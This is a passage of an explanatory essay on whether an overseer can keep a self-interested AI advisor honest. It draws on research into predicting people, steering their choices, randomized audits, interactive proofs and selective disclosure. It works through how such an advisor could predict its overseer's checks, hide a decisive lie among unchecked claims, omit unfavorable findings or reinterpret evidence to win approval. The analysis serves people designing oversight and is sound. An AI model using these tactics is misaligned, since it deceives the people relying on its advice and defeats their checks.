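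answer = average answer to the question + the person's deviation from it.

They then divided the deviations further, using questions that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variation in deviations, 38.8% was noise that changed from one occasion to the next. Only 6.4% came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The remaining 54.8% was stable but specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but likes cilantro less.

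The language model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific part, although it had each person's answers to hundreds of other questions. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, using the average answer as the prediction for everyone was more accurate than using the model's predictions for each individual. Training on human answers made the predictions more varied in one dataset, but in both datasets where the researchers could test it, the trained models captured less of what was specific to each person.

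The people who answered twice belong to *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for building *digital twins*, which are language models set up to answer as particular people. The paper that introduced it, *Twin-2K-500* (2025), reported that the twins' accuracy was 87% of people's own consistency. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. The twins' answers were 74.8% accurate, where 100% means no distance between the twin's answers and the person's. A model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

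Peng and colleagues also measured how well the twins' answers reflected differences between people. For each outcome, they calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers. It averaged 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on this.

These results may differ from those of Park and colleagues because the two groups asked different things. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a survey of social attitudes from an interview on related subjects and from other answers in the same survey. Peng and colleagues chose new tasks, many of them very different from anything in the twins' records. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within one dataset. The question-specific knowledge that the model recovered explained 13.4% of the variation in deviations for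 questions about policy support, but only 0.4% for the rest. A minister's political opinions may therefore be much easier to predict than her reaction to an unfamiliar problem.

The twins also tended to answer questions with a correct answer more accurately than the people they were imitating. This is a handicap for the minister's advisor, which can already judge correctly whether the project is good and gains by predicting when the engineer will be wrong.

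### Comparing these figures with the minister's threshold

The 72.8% from the social survey is not comparable to the threshold of 9/13, or 69%, so it does not show that AI systems have passed it. Most of the survey questions had more than two possible answers, and a large part of the score came from answers that many people share. The equivalent in the minister's example is expecting the engineer to dislike a project because it is bad, which the prediction accuracy r does not count.

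The nearest measured quantity is the correlation across people for a single question, since this also leaves out the average answer. For a yes-or-no question on which people divide evenly, a correlation of c is what one would get from guesses that are right with probability

r = (1 + c) / 2.

The engineer's opinions are split almost evenly, so this gives a rough conversion. The correlations for Ahn and colleagues are calculated from the share of variation each method explained.

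| Prediction | Correlation | Equivalent r |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins on new tasks (Peng and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Language model, best of four datasets (Ahn and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions (Ahn and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| The person's own answer about four weeks earlier (Ahn and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.81 |

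By this measure the language models fall short of 9/13, but a correlation of 0.20 can still do harm. At r = 0.6, the minister had already lost four of the ten points she gained from the engineer, and a simple bet on his opinion no longer deterred lying. The ordinary regression in the third row had no more information about the individual than the language model did, but it could learn from other people's answers to the same question. An advisor with records of many engineers' judgments of similar projects would have a similar advantage.

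The conversion can't show what r would be for a real minister. Volunteers in these studies gave their own opinions, whereas her advisor has to predict an engineer's professional judgment of a particular project, which could be easier or harder.

### Steering people with a rough model

Other researchers have tried to predict what people do next instead of what they think. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Given what a new participant had seen and done so far, the trained model assigned an average probability of about 64% (a geometric mean) to the person's actual next choice, compared with 56% for the same model without this training and about 57% for specialized psychological models.

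Centaur predicts people less well outside the experiments it was trained on. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a specialized model predicted people better than Centaur on a card-sorting task that Centaur wasn't trained on. Peng and colleagues got worse results when they built their digital twins on Centaur than on GPT-4.1. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur models behavior without modeling the thinking behind it. That objection matters for psychology, but an advisor only needs to predict behavior to gain approval.

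An AI system may not need to predict a person very well to influence their choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked people to choose between two squares 100 times and told them after each choice whether it had earned a reward. A computer program had to assign 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but it was designed to make people prefer one of them.

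The researchers first trained a small neural network, with at most ten units in its memory, to imitate the choices of 484 earlier players. The program then practiced on this network until it could steer the network's choices. It went on to get 157 new people to choose the target square 70% of the time. It put rewards on the target when a person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. An advisor that recommends bad projects only when it expects the engineer to like them uses its predictions in the same way.

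In a second experiment, the program had no information about the individual. People had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. By rearranging the symbols, the program raised the average number of errors in 350 attempts from 9.5 to 11.7. The effect is small, but it came from a model of people in general. The model still had to be of people. When the researchers tested the program trained for the squares game against a standard learning algorithm, the algorithm chose the target only 55% of the time.

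Later work suggests that steering people's choices doesn't even require a trained model of choice. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports a competition on a nearly identical task, which tested whether mathematical models of choice or general psychological principles are better at shaping behavior. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the entry that produced the strongest bias among 3,521 participants. That entry relied on a hunch that people like regularity. Rewards on the target side followed an easy pattern, which broke down whenever someone tried the other side. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, about as often as in the earlier experiment, and those who chose it most tended to earn less.

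Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in conversations. In their study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents with a hidden aim shifted people's choices, and giving those agents established psychological tactics made little further difference.

The players in the reward games could learn about the squares only from feedback that the program controlled. The experiments therefore show how little an advisor needs to know about people to influence them when they have no independent way to check what they are told. They are weaker evidence about someone like the minister, who has an engineer to consult.

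### Do personalized messages persuade better?

If knowing a person's traits gave an advisor much power over her, messages tailored to those traits should persuade much better than generic ones. The evidence is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues as showing that personal data raise the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. But that experiment compared human debaters with a GPT-4 that had the data, so the figure also reflects how well GPT-4 argues in general. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) both cite other studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic message. Direct tests were still rare in late 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalization.

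In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more in donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader that misjudges its listener can therefore do worse than one that doesn't tailor its appeal, like the advisor that mistook a cautious official for the minister and got nothing approved.

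These results are only mildly reassuring for the minister, because the experiments mostly tested messages tailored to traits like age, politics and values. Her advisor gains from knowing what the engineer told her, and it could exploit that even with a recommendation worded identically for everyone.

### Facts just learned and checks not yet chosen

These studies predict fairly stable opinions and habits from earlier records. None of them tests whether an AI system can guess a fact that someone learned this morning. Ye and colleagues note that Chiron treats a person's records as a single snapshot, and that it would need dated records to separate lasting traits from passing states. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues used, if a person changed an answer because of something they had learned between the two occasions, the change would have counted as noise.

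An advisor can learn almost nothing from the minister's personality about what an engineer said on the telephone. It might still find out from her diary, the engineer's emails or how she words her question. In the interviews that Park and colleagues collected, people revealed a lot that they hadn't been asked about. The researchers estimated that the transcripts directly contained the answers to about one survey question in ten, and gave grounds for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, prediction accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

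For a fact the person has just learned, the advisor's prediction accuracy could be close to chance or close to perfect, depending on what information has reached the advisor. Average accuracies from studies of personality and opinion are a poor guide in either case.

If the minister hasn't yet decided whom to call, the advisor has to predict both her choice and the answer she will get. People's choices follow patterns, as the experiments with squares show, and she may always call the same two engineers. A model of her habits could detect that, but it wouldn't help predict a choice she made by rolling a fair die.

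## Can one unpredictable check bind an advisor that knows far more?

Even if the minister rolls a die to decide what to check, a single check may cover only a small part of what the advisor has told her. In the earlier examples, the engineer gave a rough opinion of a whole project. Suppose instead that the minister can establish one fact for certain, such as the result of a soil test, while the advisor makes claims about many facts. Whether one such check can keep the advisor honest about all of them depends on how she chooses it and on what the advisor would gain from a lie.

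### One test for two skills

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, give the example of a firm that wants to know how good a programmer is at math and coding. Each skill is a number between 0 and 1. The candidate knows both numbers and wants the firm to believe that the total of the two is as high as possible. The firm has time for only one test, which measures one skill exactly.

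If the firm always tests math, it learns nothing about coding. If it lets the candidate pick the test, it learns how good he is at his better skill, but only that the other is lower. It can learn both skills by using a lottery. The candidate states a number p, then takes the math test with probability p and the coding test otherwise. An honest candidate with math skill x and coding skill y states the share of his total skill that comes from math, p = x/(x + y), and the firm combines p with the test result to work out the other skill.

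A candidate with x = 0.6 and y = 0.2 answers honestly if he states 0.75. The firm then concludes that his total is 0.8 whichever test he takes, because a math result of 0.6 is three-quarters of 0.8 and a coding result of 0.2 is one-quarter of 0.8. The table shows what happens if he states something else.

| Stated p | Apparent total after math test | Apparent total after coding test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
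| 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 (honest) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

The apparent total is x/p with probability p and y/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, so its average is x + y whatever p is. The candidate can raise the apparent total from one test only by making that test less likely.

This fails if he knows which test is coming. If he knows it will be math, he can state p = 0.4, and the firm will take his math score of 0.6 to be 40% of his total and conclude that the total is 1.5. Even partial information about the test helps him. Suppose the firm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives the math test if the number is below p. A candidate who learns only whether the number is above or below one-half can raise the firm's average estimate of his total from 0.8 to about 1.08, without ever appearing to have a skill above 1.

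This lottery works whatever the firm believes about candidates beforehand, whereas the bets on the engineer's opinion worked only if the minister knew how accurate the engineer was. The firm also doesn't have to commit to the lottery in advance, because once it has heard p, it expects to reach the same total from either test. Candidates who dislike risk have even less reason to lie, since lying makes the firm's impression of them uncertain. The test has to be accurate, though Carroll and Egorov found in an example that a little noise does little harm.

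### What a lie can gain

The same reasoning covers any number of claims if their values add up. Suppose an advisor lists 100 clinics as ready to open, and the minister pays one unit of money for each. She visits one at random and pays nothing for any of them if it isn't ready. If 99 clinics are ready, an honest advisor gets 99. An advisor that lists all 100 gets 100 unless she happens to visit the unready one, which also averages 99. If five clinics are unready, both advisors average 95. One visit is therefore enough to ensure that lying gains nothing on average, however many clinics the advisor lies about. If some clinics cost more than others, she should visit each with a probability equal to its share of the total cost.

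Carroll and Egorov show exactly when one check can reveal everything. With two skills, it can if seeming good at both is worth no more to the candidate than the combined value of seeming good only at math and seeming good only at coding. This is always true when the payoff is *submodular*, meaning that an extra strength is worth no more to someone who already has other strengths than to someone who has none. For example, a firm that cares only about a candidate's better skill can ask which skill that is and test it.

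One check can't reveal everything when the payoff is *strictly supermodular*, meaning that each strength is worth more in combination with others. Suppose the firm cares only about the weaker of a candidate's two skills, coding and math. A candidate who has only one will claim both unless the firm is certain to test the missing skill. The firm has only one test, so it can't deter both coders who know no math and mathematicians who can't code.

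A decision to approve or reject often has this second form. Suppose the firm hires anyone whose total is at least 1. Someone with two skills of 0.6 gets the job, but either skill alone would not be enough. The candidate who totals 0.8 is rejected if he is honest, but if he states p = 0.6, he has a 60% chance of taking the math test and appearing to total exactly 1.

### When the decision is yes or no

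The decision-maker can still reduce her mistakes in such cases. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study an advisor that always wants approval, such as a consultant who benefits if a project goes ahead, whatever its merits. In their main example, a project has two scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and deserves approval if they total at least 1. The decision-maker can check only one score.

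If she ignores the advisor, checks one score and approves when it is at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. If she lets the advisor choose which score to show her and approves only when it is at least 2/3, she is wrong a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. She sets a higher bar because she knows she is seeing the better score. If she instead asks the advisor for both scores, tosses a coin to decide which one to check and approves when the advisor's claim about that score is true, she is wrong a quarter of the time, the same as when she ignores the advisor.

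In other cases she needs the coin. Suppose a project has three aspects, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves approval if at least two are good. The advisor names two aspects as good, and she checks one of them at random. A project with only one good aspect then gets through half the time, so she misjudges 3/16 of all projects, or about 19%. Without randomness, she would misjudge at least 25%. But if the advisor can predict the coin with accuracy r, it can get her to check the good aspect with probability r, and she misjudges 3r/8 of all projects. If r is above 2/3, she would do better without the coin.

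Glazer and Rubinstein also show that with two aspects, the decision-maker never has to be wrong more than a third of the time. If a share δ of projects is good, rejecting everything makes her wrong δ of the time. Checking a random aspect makes her wrong at most (1 − δ)/2 of the time, because an advisor with a bad project must lie about at least one aspect, and she catches the lie at least half the time. The smaller of these two error rates is never above 1/3. This guarantee doesn't help the minister, who is wrong only 30% of the time when she rejects everything.

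### Steering the check

The rules above tell the decision-maker how to respond to each message. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that she can still end up following the best rule even if nothing binds her to it, because the advisor can behave in a way that makes following it her best choice. But other outcomes are also possible, and some are better for the advisor.

In *Checking Cheap Talk*, Ball and Gao (2025) look for those outcomes in a market where a buyer hears a seller's message and then checks one feature of her choice. Each feature is either good or bad, so she can't protect herself by setting a higher standard for the feature she checks. In their numerical example, a product has four features, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the product is worth that number to her. If the price is 2 and she has no advice, she checks a random feature and buys if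 it is good. She buys half the time and gains 0.5 on average.

Now the seller names the two best features without revealing whether they are good. The buyer checks one of them and buys if it is good. If it is bad, she walks away, since at most one of the four features can then be good. She can't do better by checking a feature the seller didn't name. Sales rise from 50% to 70%, while her average gain stays at 0.5. If the seller names the three best features instead, sales are 60% and her average gain rises slightly, to 0.53. The seller's message therefore influences her even though nothing binds either side, but the seller gets most of the benefit.

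Ball and Gao also find a limit on what one check can achieve in any such outcome. On average, a product with j − 1 good features must sell at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. This is because the seller of the worse product can always copy the message for the better one, and the check usually doesn't reveal the difference. If a product has 100 features, a single flaw therefore reduces its sales by at most 1%, even if the flaw makes the product worthless.

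### What people did with one check

*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested a similar situation on 540 students at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. In the main version, a hand was good if the cards totaled at least 11. The receiver earned money for accepting good hands and rejecting bad ones, while the sender earned money whenever the receiver accepted.

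| What the receiver could see | Receiver right (%) | Bad hands reported truthfully (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither card | 52 | 12 |
| One card, chosen by the receiver | 78 | 19 |
| One card, chosen by the sender | 77 | 20 |

Receivers who saw neither card did worse than the 56% they would have got by rejecting every hand. Seeing one card helped a great deal, and who chose the card made no significant difference.

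The check did not make senders significantly more truthful about bad hands, so most of its value came from the evidence it provided. But senders told smaller lies when they knew the receiver would see a card. They claimed that a bad hand totaled exactly 11 for 42% of bad hands when the receiver chose the card, compared with 22% when she saw neither card.

An earlier version of the paper, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), calculates how other ways of checking would have done against the same senders. A receiver who checked a random card, and accepted if the sender had claimed a good hand and told the truth about that card, would have been right 79% of the time. One who always checked the higher claim, and also required that card to be at least 7, would have been right 85% of the time. An unpredictable check was therefore not the best response to these senders, who often made mistakes. Against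 a sender who makes no mistakes, a receiver can expect to be right at most 81% of the time. The real receivers checked the higher claim about 65% of the time.

### A hundred claims and ten checks

AI advice often comes as a long report, and the minister's staff may have time to check only a small part of it. Suppose a report makes 100 factual claims and the staff check a random sample.

| False claims | Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one false claim |
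|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 5 | 45 | 95% |
| 1 | 95 | 95% |

The chance that all five false claims escape the sample is 90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58, which leaves a 42% chance of catching at least one. A random audit is good at detecting widespread lying, but it usually misses a single lie. This wouldn't matter much if each claim affected the decision only a little, as in the clinic example. But one lie about whether a dam's foundations are sound could make a bad project look good, and ten checks would miss it 90% of the time.

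A penalty can help deter lies. Suppose approval is worth G to the advisor, and if the staff find a lie, the minister rejects the project and charges the advisor a penalty F. A single decisive lie has a 10% chance of being caught. It gains nothing on average if 0.1F is at least 0.9G, so F must be at least 9G. A penalty of 1.4G can deter an advisor that needs five lies. The bets on a 51% engineer required stakes of at least 25G, and honest advisors often lost them. Here an honest advisor never pays the penalty if the checks are reliable. But if the staff wrongly fault one true claim in a hundred, an honest report fails a ten-claim audit almost 10% of the time.

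The staff could also check the claims that matter most. If only ten of the hundred could change the minister's decision, they could check all ten and be sure of finding a decisive lie. But they would need to know which ten those were, and the advisor may understand that better than they do. If they instead check ten claims at random, they have to keep the selection secret until the advisor has finished the report. Otherwise, the advisor could put its lie among the 90 claims they won't check.

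### Questions with hidden coin flips

A single lie can escape an audit because it affects only one claim out of many. Computer scientists have found ways of asking questions that almost certainly expose even one lie. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the *interactive proof* in 1985. In it, a *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* that has unlimited computing power and may lie.

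Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson gave an example that uses graphs, meaning networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The verifier could test the claim by trying every relabeling, but a graph with 30 points has about 2.7 × 10³² of them.

The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, then shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs really are different, the prover can always work out the answer. If they are isomorphic (the same apart from their labels), the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess, however much computing power it has. A prover that falsely claimed the graphs were different has a 1/2 chance of surviving one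 round and a 1/2²⁰ chance of surviving 20, which is less than one in a million.

The verifier's coin flips provide no evidence about whether the graphs are isomorphic, but they are almost as useful as they could be for checking the prover. She can flip as many coins as she likes without knowing anything about the graphs that the prover doesn't.

The coin has to stay hidden, since a prover that could see it would pass every round. But partial prediction does much less damage here than it did with the engineer, who became useless to the minister once the advisor could guess his opinion with an accuracy of 9/13. If its errors were independent from round to round, a prover that could guess each coin flip that well would survive 20 rounds about once in 1,600 attempts, and 38 rounds would bring its chances back below one in a million. More rounds solve the problem because an honest prover never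 gives a wrong answer, so the verifier can reject after a single mistake.

Secret coins are convenient but not necessary. In *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (1986), Goldwasser and Sipser proved that a verifier can check any claim of this kind with coins that the prover sees as soon as she flips them. For the two graphs, the method relies on counting their relabeled versions. Leaving aside graphs with symmetries, which need a small correction, two different graphs have twice as many relabeled versions between them as two isomorphic ones. The verifier publicly picks a target number and a random rule that assigns a number to every possible graph, then asks the prover for a relabeled version that hits the target. With a suitable range of numbers, such a version exists at least 3/8 of the time if the graphs are different and at most 1/4 of the time if they aren't,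 so she can tell which is true after enough repetitions. Seeing the coins doesn't help the prover, because it can't create relabeled versions that don't exist. But she must still flip them after the prover has made its claim, or it could choose a false claim to suit them.

Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the problems whose answers a verifier can check by questioning a prover (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). One example is determining which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

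The central technique, which Shamir took from Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, turns a claim into a statement about the total of a formula over every combination of its variables' values. With 100 yes-or-no variables, that total has about 10³⁰ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up. Instead, she asks the prover for a formula showing how the total depends on one variable, checks that it agrees with the prover's earlier claim, replaces that variable with a random number, and moves on to the next. If the original total was false, any formula that passes her first check must be false too. Two different formulas of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so if she draws from a billion numbers, the prover almost certainly has to defend another false statement in the next round. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and she does the last calculation herself. She accepts a false total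 with a probability of at most 300 in a billion, even if the prover lied about only one of the 10³⁰ terms.

An interactive proof requires an exactly stated claim, such as "these graphs are not isomorphic", where the verifier has both graphs in front of her. "This project is good" is too vague to prove. The minister could use an interactive proof to check that a project stays within budget under every combination of delays on a list, according to a given cost model. The proof would not show that the list was complete or the costs realistic, and neither would a proof that a computer checks line by line. The advisor could also choose to prove only true claims that favored approval. For a proof to be useful, the minister would first have to turn what she cares about into a mathematical statement, and she might need the advisor's help to do it.

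### When easier checking makes things worse

A decision-maker who can verify more of what an advisor reports is not always better off, because the advisor may change what it finds out or reveals. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024), the advisor starts out knowing no more than the decision-maker and privately decides what to investigate. When it can prove enough of what it finds, it doesn't deceive her, but it chooses to stay ignorant of some things.

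If the minister could verify any finding the advisor reported, the advisor's best plan would be to run a test that sorted projects as the 3/7 rule does, and she would still be right only 70% of the time. If she can verify only proof that a project is certainly good, the advisor has to find out everything to win any approvals. It then gets 30 of every 100 projects approved, and she is always right. Escudé proves that this arrangement is the best one for the decision-maker in general. This result matters for an AI system that still has to choose which analyses to run, but not for one that already knows the answer.

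Cheaper checks can also backfire. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies an advisor that pays more to give more informative advice. After hearing the advice, each decision-maker can pay to learn the state for certain. The cost of this check varies from person to person, and the advisor doesn't know it.

In one part of their model, lowering the cost of checks leads to more checking but worse decisions. This example uses the minister's prior of 0.3 and threshold of 0.5, and assumes a loss of 1 for a wrong decision. The cost of a check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to about 0.71 at first, and then anything from 0 to 0.5. For a fairly high price of information (2.4 in the model's units), the formulas give these results.

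| Per 100 projects | Expensive checks | Cheaper checks |
|---|---|---|
| Projects the minister checks | 42 | 60 |
| Projects she approves | 39 | 18 |
| Decisions she gets right | 91 | 88 |

While checks are expensive, the advisor follows the 3/7 rule, and the decision-maker approves many recommended projects without checking. When checks become cheaper, she would check every recommended project and approve only the 30 good ones. Without advice, she would still find and approve 18 good projects herself. The extra 12 approvals aren't worth what the information costs the advisor, so it stops giving advice. She then has to check projects the advisor would have ruled out, and she misses some good ones.

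She is worse off overall, even though she spends slightly less on checks in total. The advisor loses too, since the money it saves doesn't make up for the lost approvals. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that this can happen for any prior below the threshold, and that it doesn't require everyone to have exactly the same threshold.

The result depends on information being expensive for the advisor. If information were free, the same fall in the cost of checks would lead the advisor to recommend fewer bad projects, and the minister would be right about 95% of the time instead of 91%. An AI system can write another page of advice for almost nothing, so cheaper checks would probably help the minister when the advisor already has the facts. They are more likely to backfire when the advice depends on new surveys or trials that the advisor's owner has to pay for.

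## Can the advisor leave the facts alone and change what they seem to mean?

An audit checks for false statements, so an accurate but one-sided report always passes. The minister could check all hundred of its claims and learn only that they are true. Whether the report misleads her depends on what she concludes about the facts it leaves out.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that omissions sometimes can't mislead a suspicious listener. Suppose a project has one of ten equally common grades, from 1 to 10. The advisor wants the project to get as much money as possible. It can prove the grade or stay silent, but it can't lie. The minister gives more money the higher she expects the grade to be. If the advisor always stayed silent, she would expect the average grade, 5.5, so the advisor would do better to prove any grade of 6 or above. Silence would then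 mean a grade from 1 to 5, or 3 on average, so the advisor would also prove a 4 or a 5. That lowers the average for silence to 2, so it would prove a 3 as well, and then a 2. In the end the advisor is silent only about projects with the lowest grade, and the minister treats silence as proof of that grade. Economists call this *unraveling*.

The argument depends on the minister giving a little more money for every improvement. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that it can fail when she can only say yes or no. Suppose the top three grades are good and the advisor may make any true statement about the grade, however vague. Whenever the grade is 5 or higher, the advisor tells her only that. Three of those six grades are good, so her belief is 0.5 and she approves. The advisor gets 60 approvals in a hundred, as many as with the 3/7 rule, even though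 it is no longer bound by a rule and everything it tells her is true. It has no reason to be more exact about a project of grade 10, because she approves it anyway.

The minister can do better by assuming that a vague statement describes the worst project it could truthfully describe. The advisor then has to prove that a good project is at least grade 8, and she always decides correctly. Under both arrangements, neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, so the outcome depends a lot on whether she starts out suspicious. Her suspicion also works only if she knows that the advisor could have been more exact.

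### The best three findings out of twenty

The decision-maker will find it harder to judge how suspicious to be when she doesn't know how much evidence the advisor has. Suppose it has 20 separate findings about a project. Each had a 60% chance of being favorable if the project is good and a 40% chance if it is bad. Ten are favorable and ten are not, so they leave the probability that the project is good unchanged at 0.3. The advisor shows her three favorable ones. Her estimate should depend on what set of findings she thinks they came from.

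| What the minister assumes | Probability that the project is good |
|---|---|
| There were only three findings | 59% |
| There were 20, and the advisor always shows the best three | 30% |
| There were 20, and the advisor shows every favorable one | 0.15% |

Under the first assumption, the minister approves the project. Under the second, the three findings are almost worthless, because even a bad project has at least three favorable findings out of 20 more than 99% of the time. Under the third, which is the reasoning behind unraveling, she concludes that the other 17 findings must be bad because the advisor would have shown any more good news it had. An advisor facing a minister who reasoned this way would show all ten favorable findings, and she would infer that the other ten were unfavorable.

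Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that there were three findings or 20, and she expects an advisor with 20 to show only three favorable ones to look like an advisor with three. Her belief should then be 33%. It is unusual for three findings to all be favorable, but 20 almost always include at least three that are, so seeing three favorable findings suggests that there were 20. They should persuade her only if she was already about 95% sure that there were only three. A careful minister is therefore hard to fool this way, but her caution also stops her from approving a project when it really has only three findings and all are favorable, even though she should.

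*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) models an expert who can hide arguments but can't invent them. The decision-maker doesn't know how many arguments exist, or whether the expert is honest and shows them all or is a persuader who always wants the same choice. The persuader exaggerates its case but usually leaves in some arguments against it. An honest expert would rarely find that every argument pointed the same way, so a completely one-sided report would give the persuader away.

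In the version where the decision-maker knows which side a persuader would favor, she should ignore the unfavorable arguments a report includes unless the report is very balanced. She can't tell from them how many others the expert has withheld. A short list of risks at the end of an AI system's recommendation is therefore poor evidence that the recommendation is fair. A persuader also exaggerates more when the decision-maker has a stronger expectation of honesty.

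Dziuda also finds that the decision-maker does better when she is more familiar with the kind of problem, because she has a better idea of how many arguments to expect. She may even prefer an expert who knows less, because that expert has fewer arguments to hide and she can estimate more closely how many are missing. This advantage matters less than the lost knowledge if the expert is likely to be honest, but it can matter more if the expert is likely to be a persuader. Greater knowledge can therefore make a biased advisor less useful to her, even though everything it tells her is true.

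The minister's best check against selection is to sample the evidence herself instead of relying on the advisor's report. If she picked three of the 20 findings at random, all three would be favorable only about one time in ten. But someone other than the advisor would have to keep the full list.

### Explaining away the engineer

Even if the minister sees all 20 findings, she still has to decide what they mean, and the advisor can help her with that too. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who add no facts but offer an explanation of data the audience already has. The audience adopts that explanation if it makes the data more probable than their own explanation does.

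In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor assumes that the same success rate applied throughout and starts out thinking every rate equally likely, so she puts the chance that the sixth company succeeds at 57%. A persuader then suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies count, and this raises the investor's estimate to 80%. The suggestion is wrong, but no document she could look up would contradict it, and it fits the record much better than her own explanation does. This exact sequence had a probability of 8.3% under the persuader's explanation and 1.7% under hers.

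There is a limit to what a persuader can do with given data. An explanation that moves her belief a long way has to link the data to something she thinks is rare, and in that case the data should have been rare too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that she can be brought to believe in a state only up to

prior probability of the state / probability of the data under her own explanation.

The limit is too loose to protect the minister. Suppose she starts with a 0.3 belief that a project is good, and the engineer who is right 60% of the time objects to it. By her own understanding, he objects to 40% of good projects and 60% of bad ones, or 54% of all projects, so his objection should make her more doubtful. But the limit on her belief is 0.3 divided by 0.54, or about 0.56, which is above her threshold for approval. The advisor could suggest that the engineer distrusts unusual designs and that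 the good projects are the unusual ones, so he objects to every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones. This explanation makes an objection 60% likely, so it fits better than her own, and it raises her belief to 0.5, which would lead her to approve the project because he objected.

When the engineer likes a project, the advisor can give the opposite explanation, that he likes every good project and 3/7 of the bad ones. If the decision-maker accepted whichever explanation came with each project, she would approve all hundred and be right 30% of the time. Under the 3/7 rule she could not lose on average, because she knew what each message meant before she received it. Here she accepts an explanation that the advisor chose after seeing the evidence.

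An objection from a more accurate engineer is harder for the advisor to explain away. Most projects are bad, so the more accurate the engineer is, the more the decision-maker expects him to object, and the better her own explanation fits when he does. Once he is right more than 75% of the time, no explanation that fits an objection as well as hers can raise her belief that the project is good to 0.5.

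Whether a longer record also protects her depends on what is in it. Any particular sequence of ten favorable and ten unfavorable findings has a probability of less than one in a million under an explanation she settled on in advance. The limit then rules out almost nothing, and the advisor can look for a reason to count some findings and discount others. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough ambiguous data, and an audience willing to consider any interpretation of it, a persuader can produce any belief that the unambiguous facts don't exclude. Enough unambiguous data restricts what a persuader can make people believe. In their example, supporters and opponents of a US presidential candidate can interpret a long record differently, but a candidate who is 29 is clearly too young for the office. For the minister, a test of whether the soil will bear a stated load protects her better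 than a thick file on local opinion.

A second advisor might not help the minister much. If an honest one told her the truth about the engineer, she would still prefer the first advisor's explanation, because it makes the engineer's objection 60% likely instead of 54%. She would prefer one explanation to any other, which is that he would have objected whatever the project was like. It makes his objection certain and leaves her belief at 0.3, so she would at least go back to rejecting everything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competing persuaders tend to push people towards explanations under which nothing that happened was surprising, so people learn little from it.

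All this assumes that people can judge explanations but can't think of their own, and that they don't allow for the persuader having chosen the explanation to suit the data. The minister can do something about the second assumption. Before she phones the engineer, she can write down what she will conclude from each possible answer, much as experimental economists now register their hypotheses before they collect data. She can also record the advisor's explanations and compare them, since otherwise she wouldn't notice that the two it gave for the engineer can't both be true.

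### Bad news first

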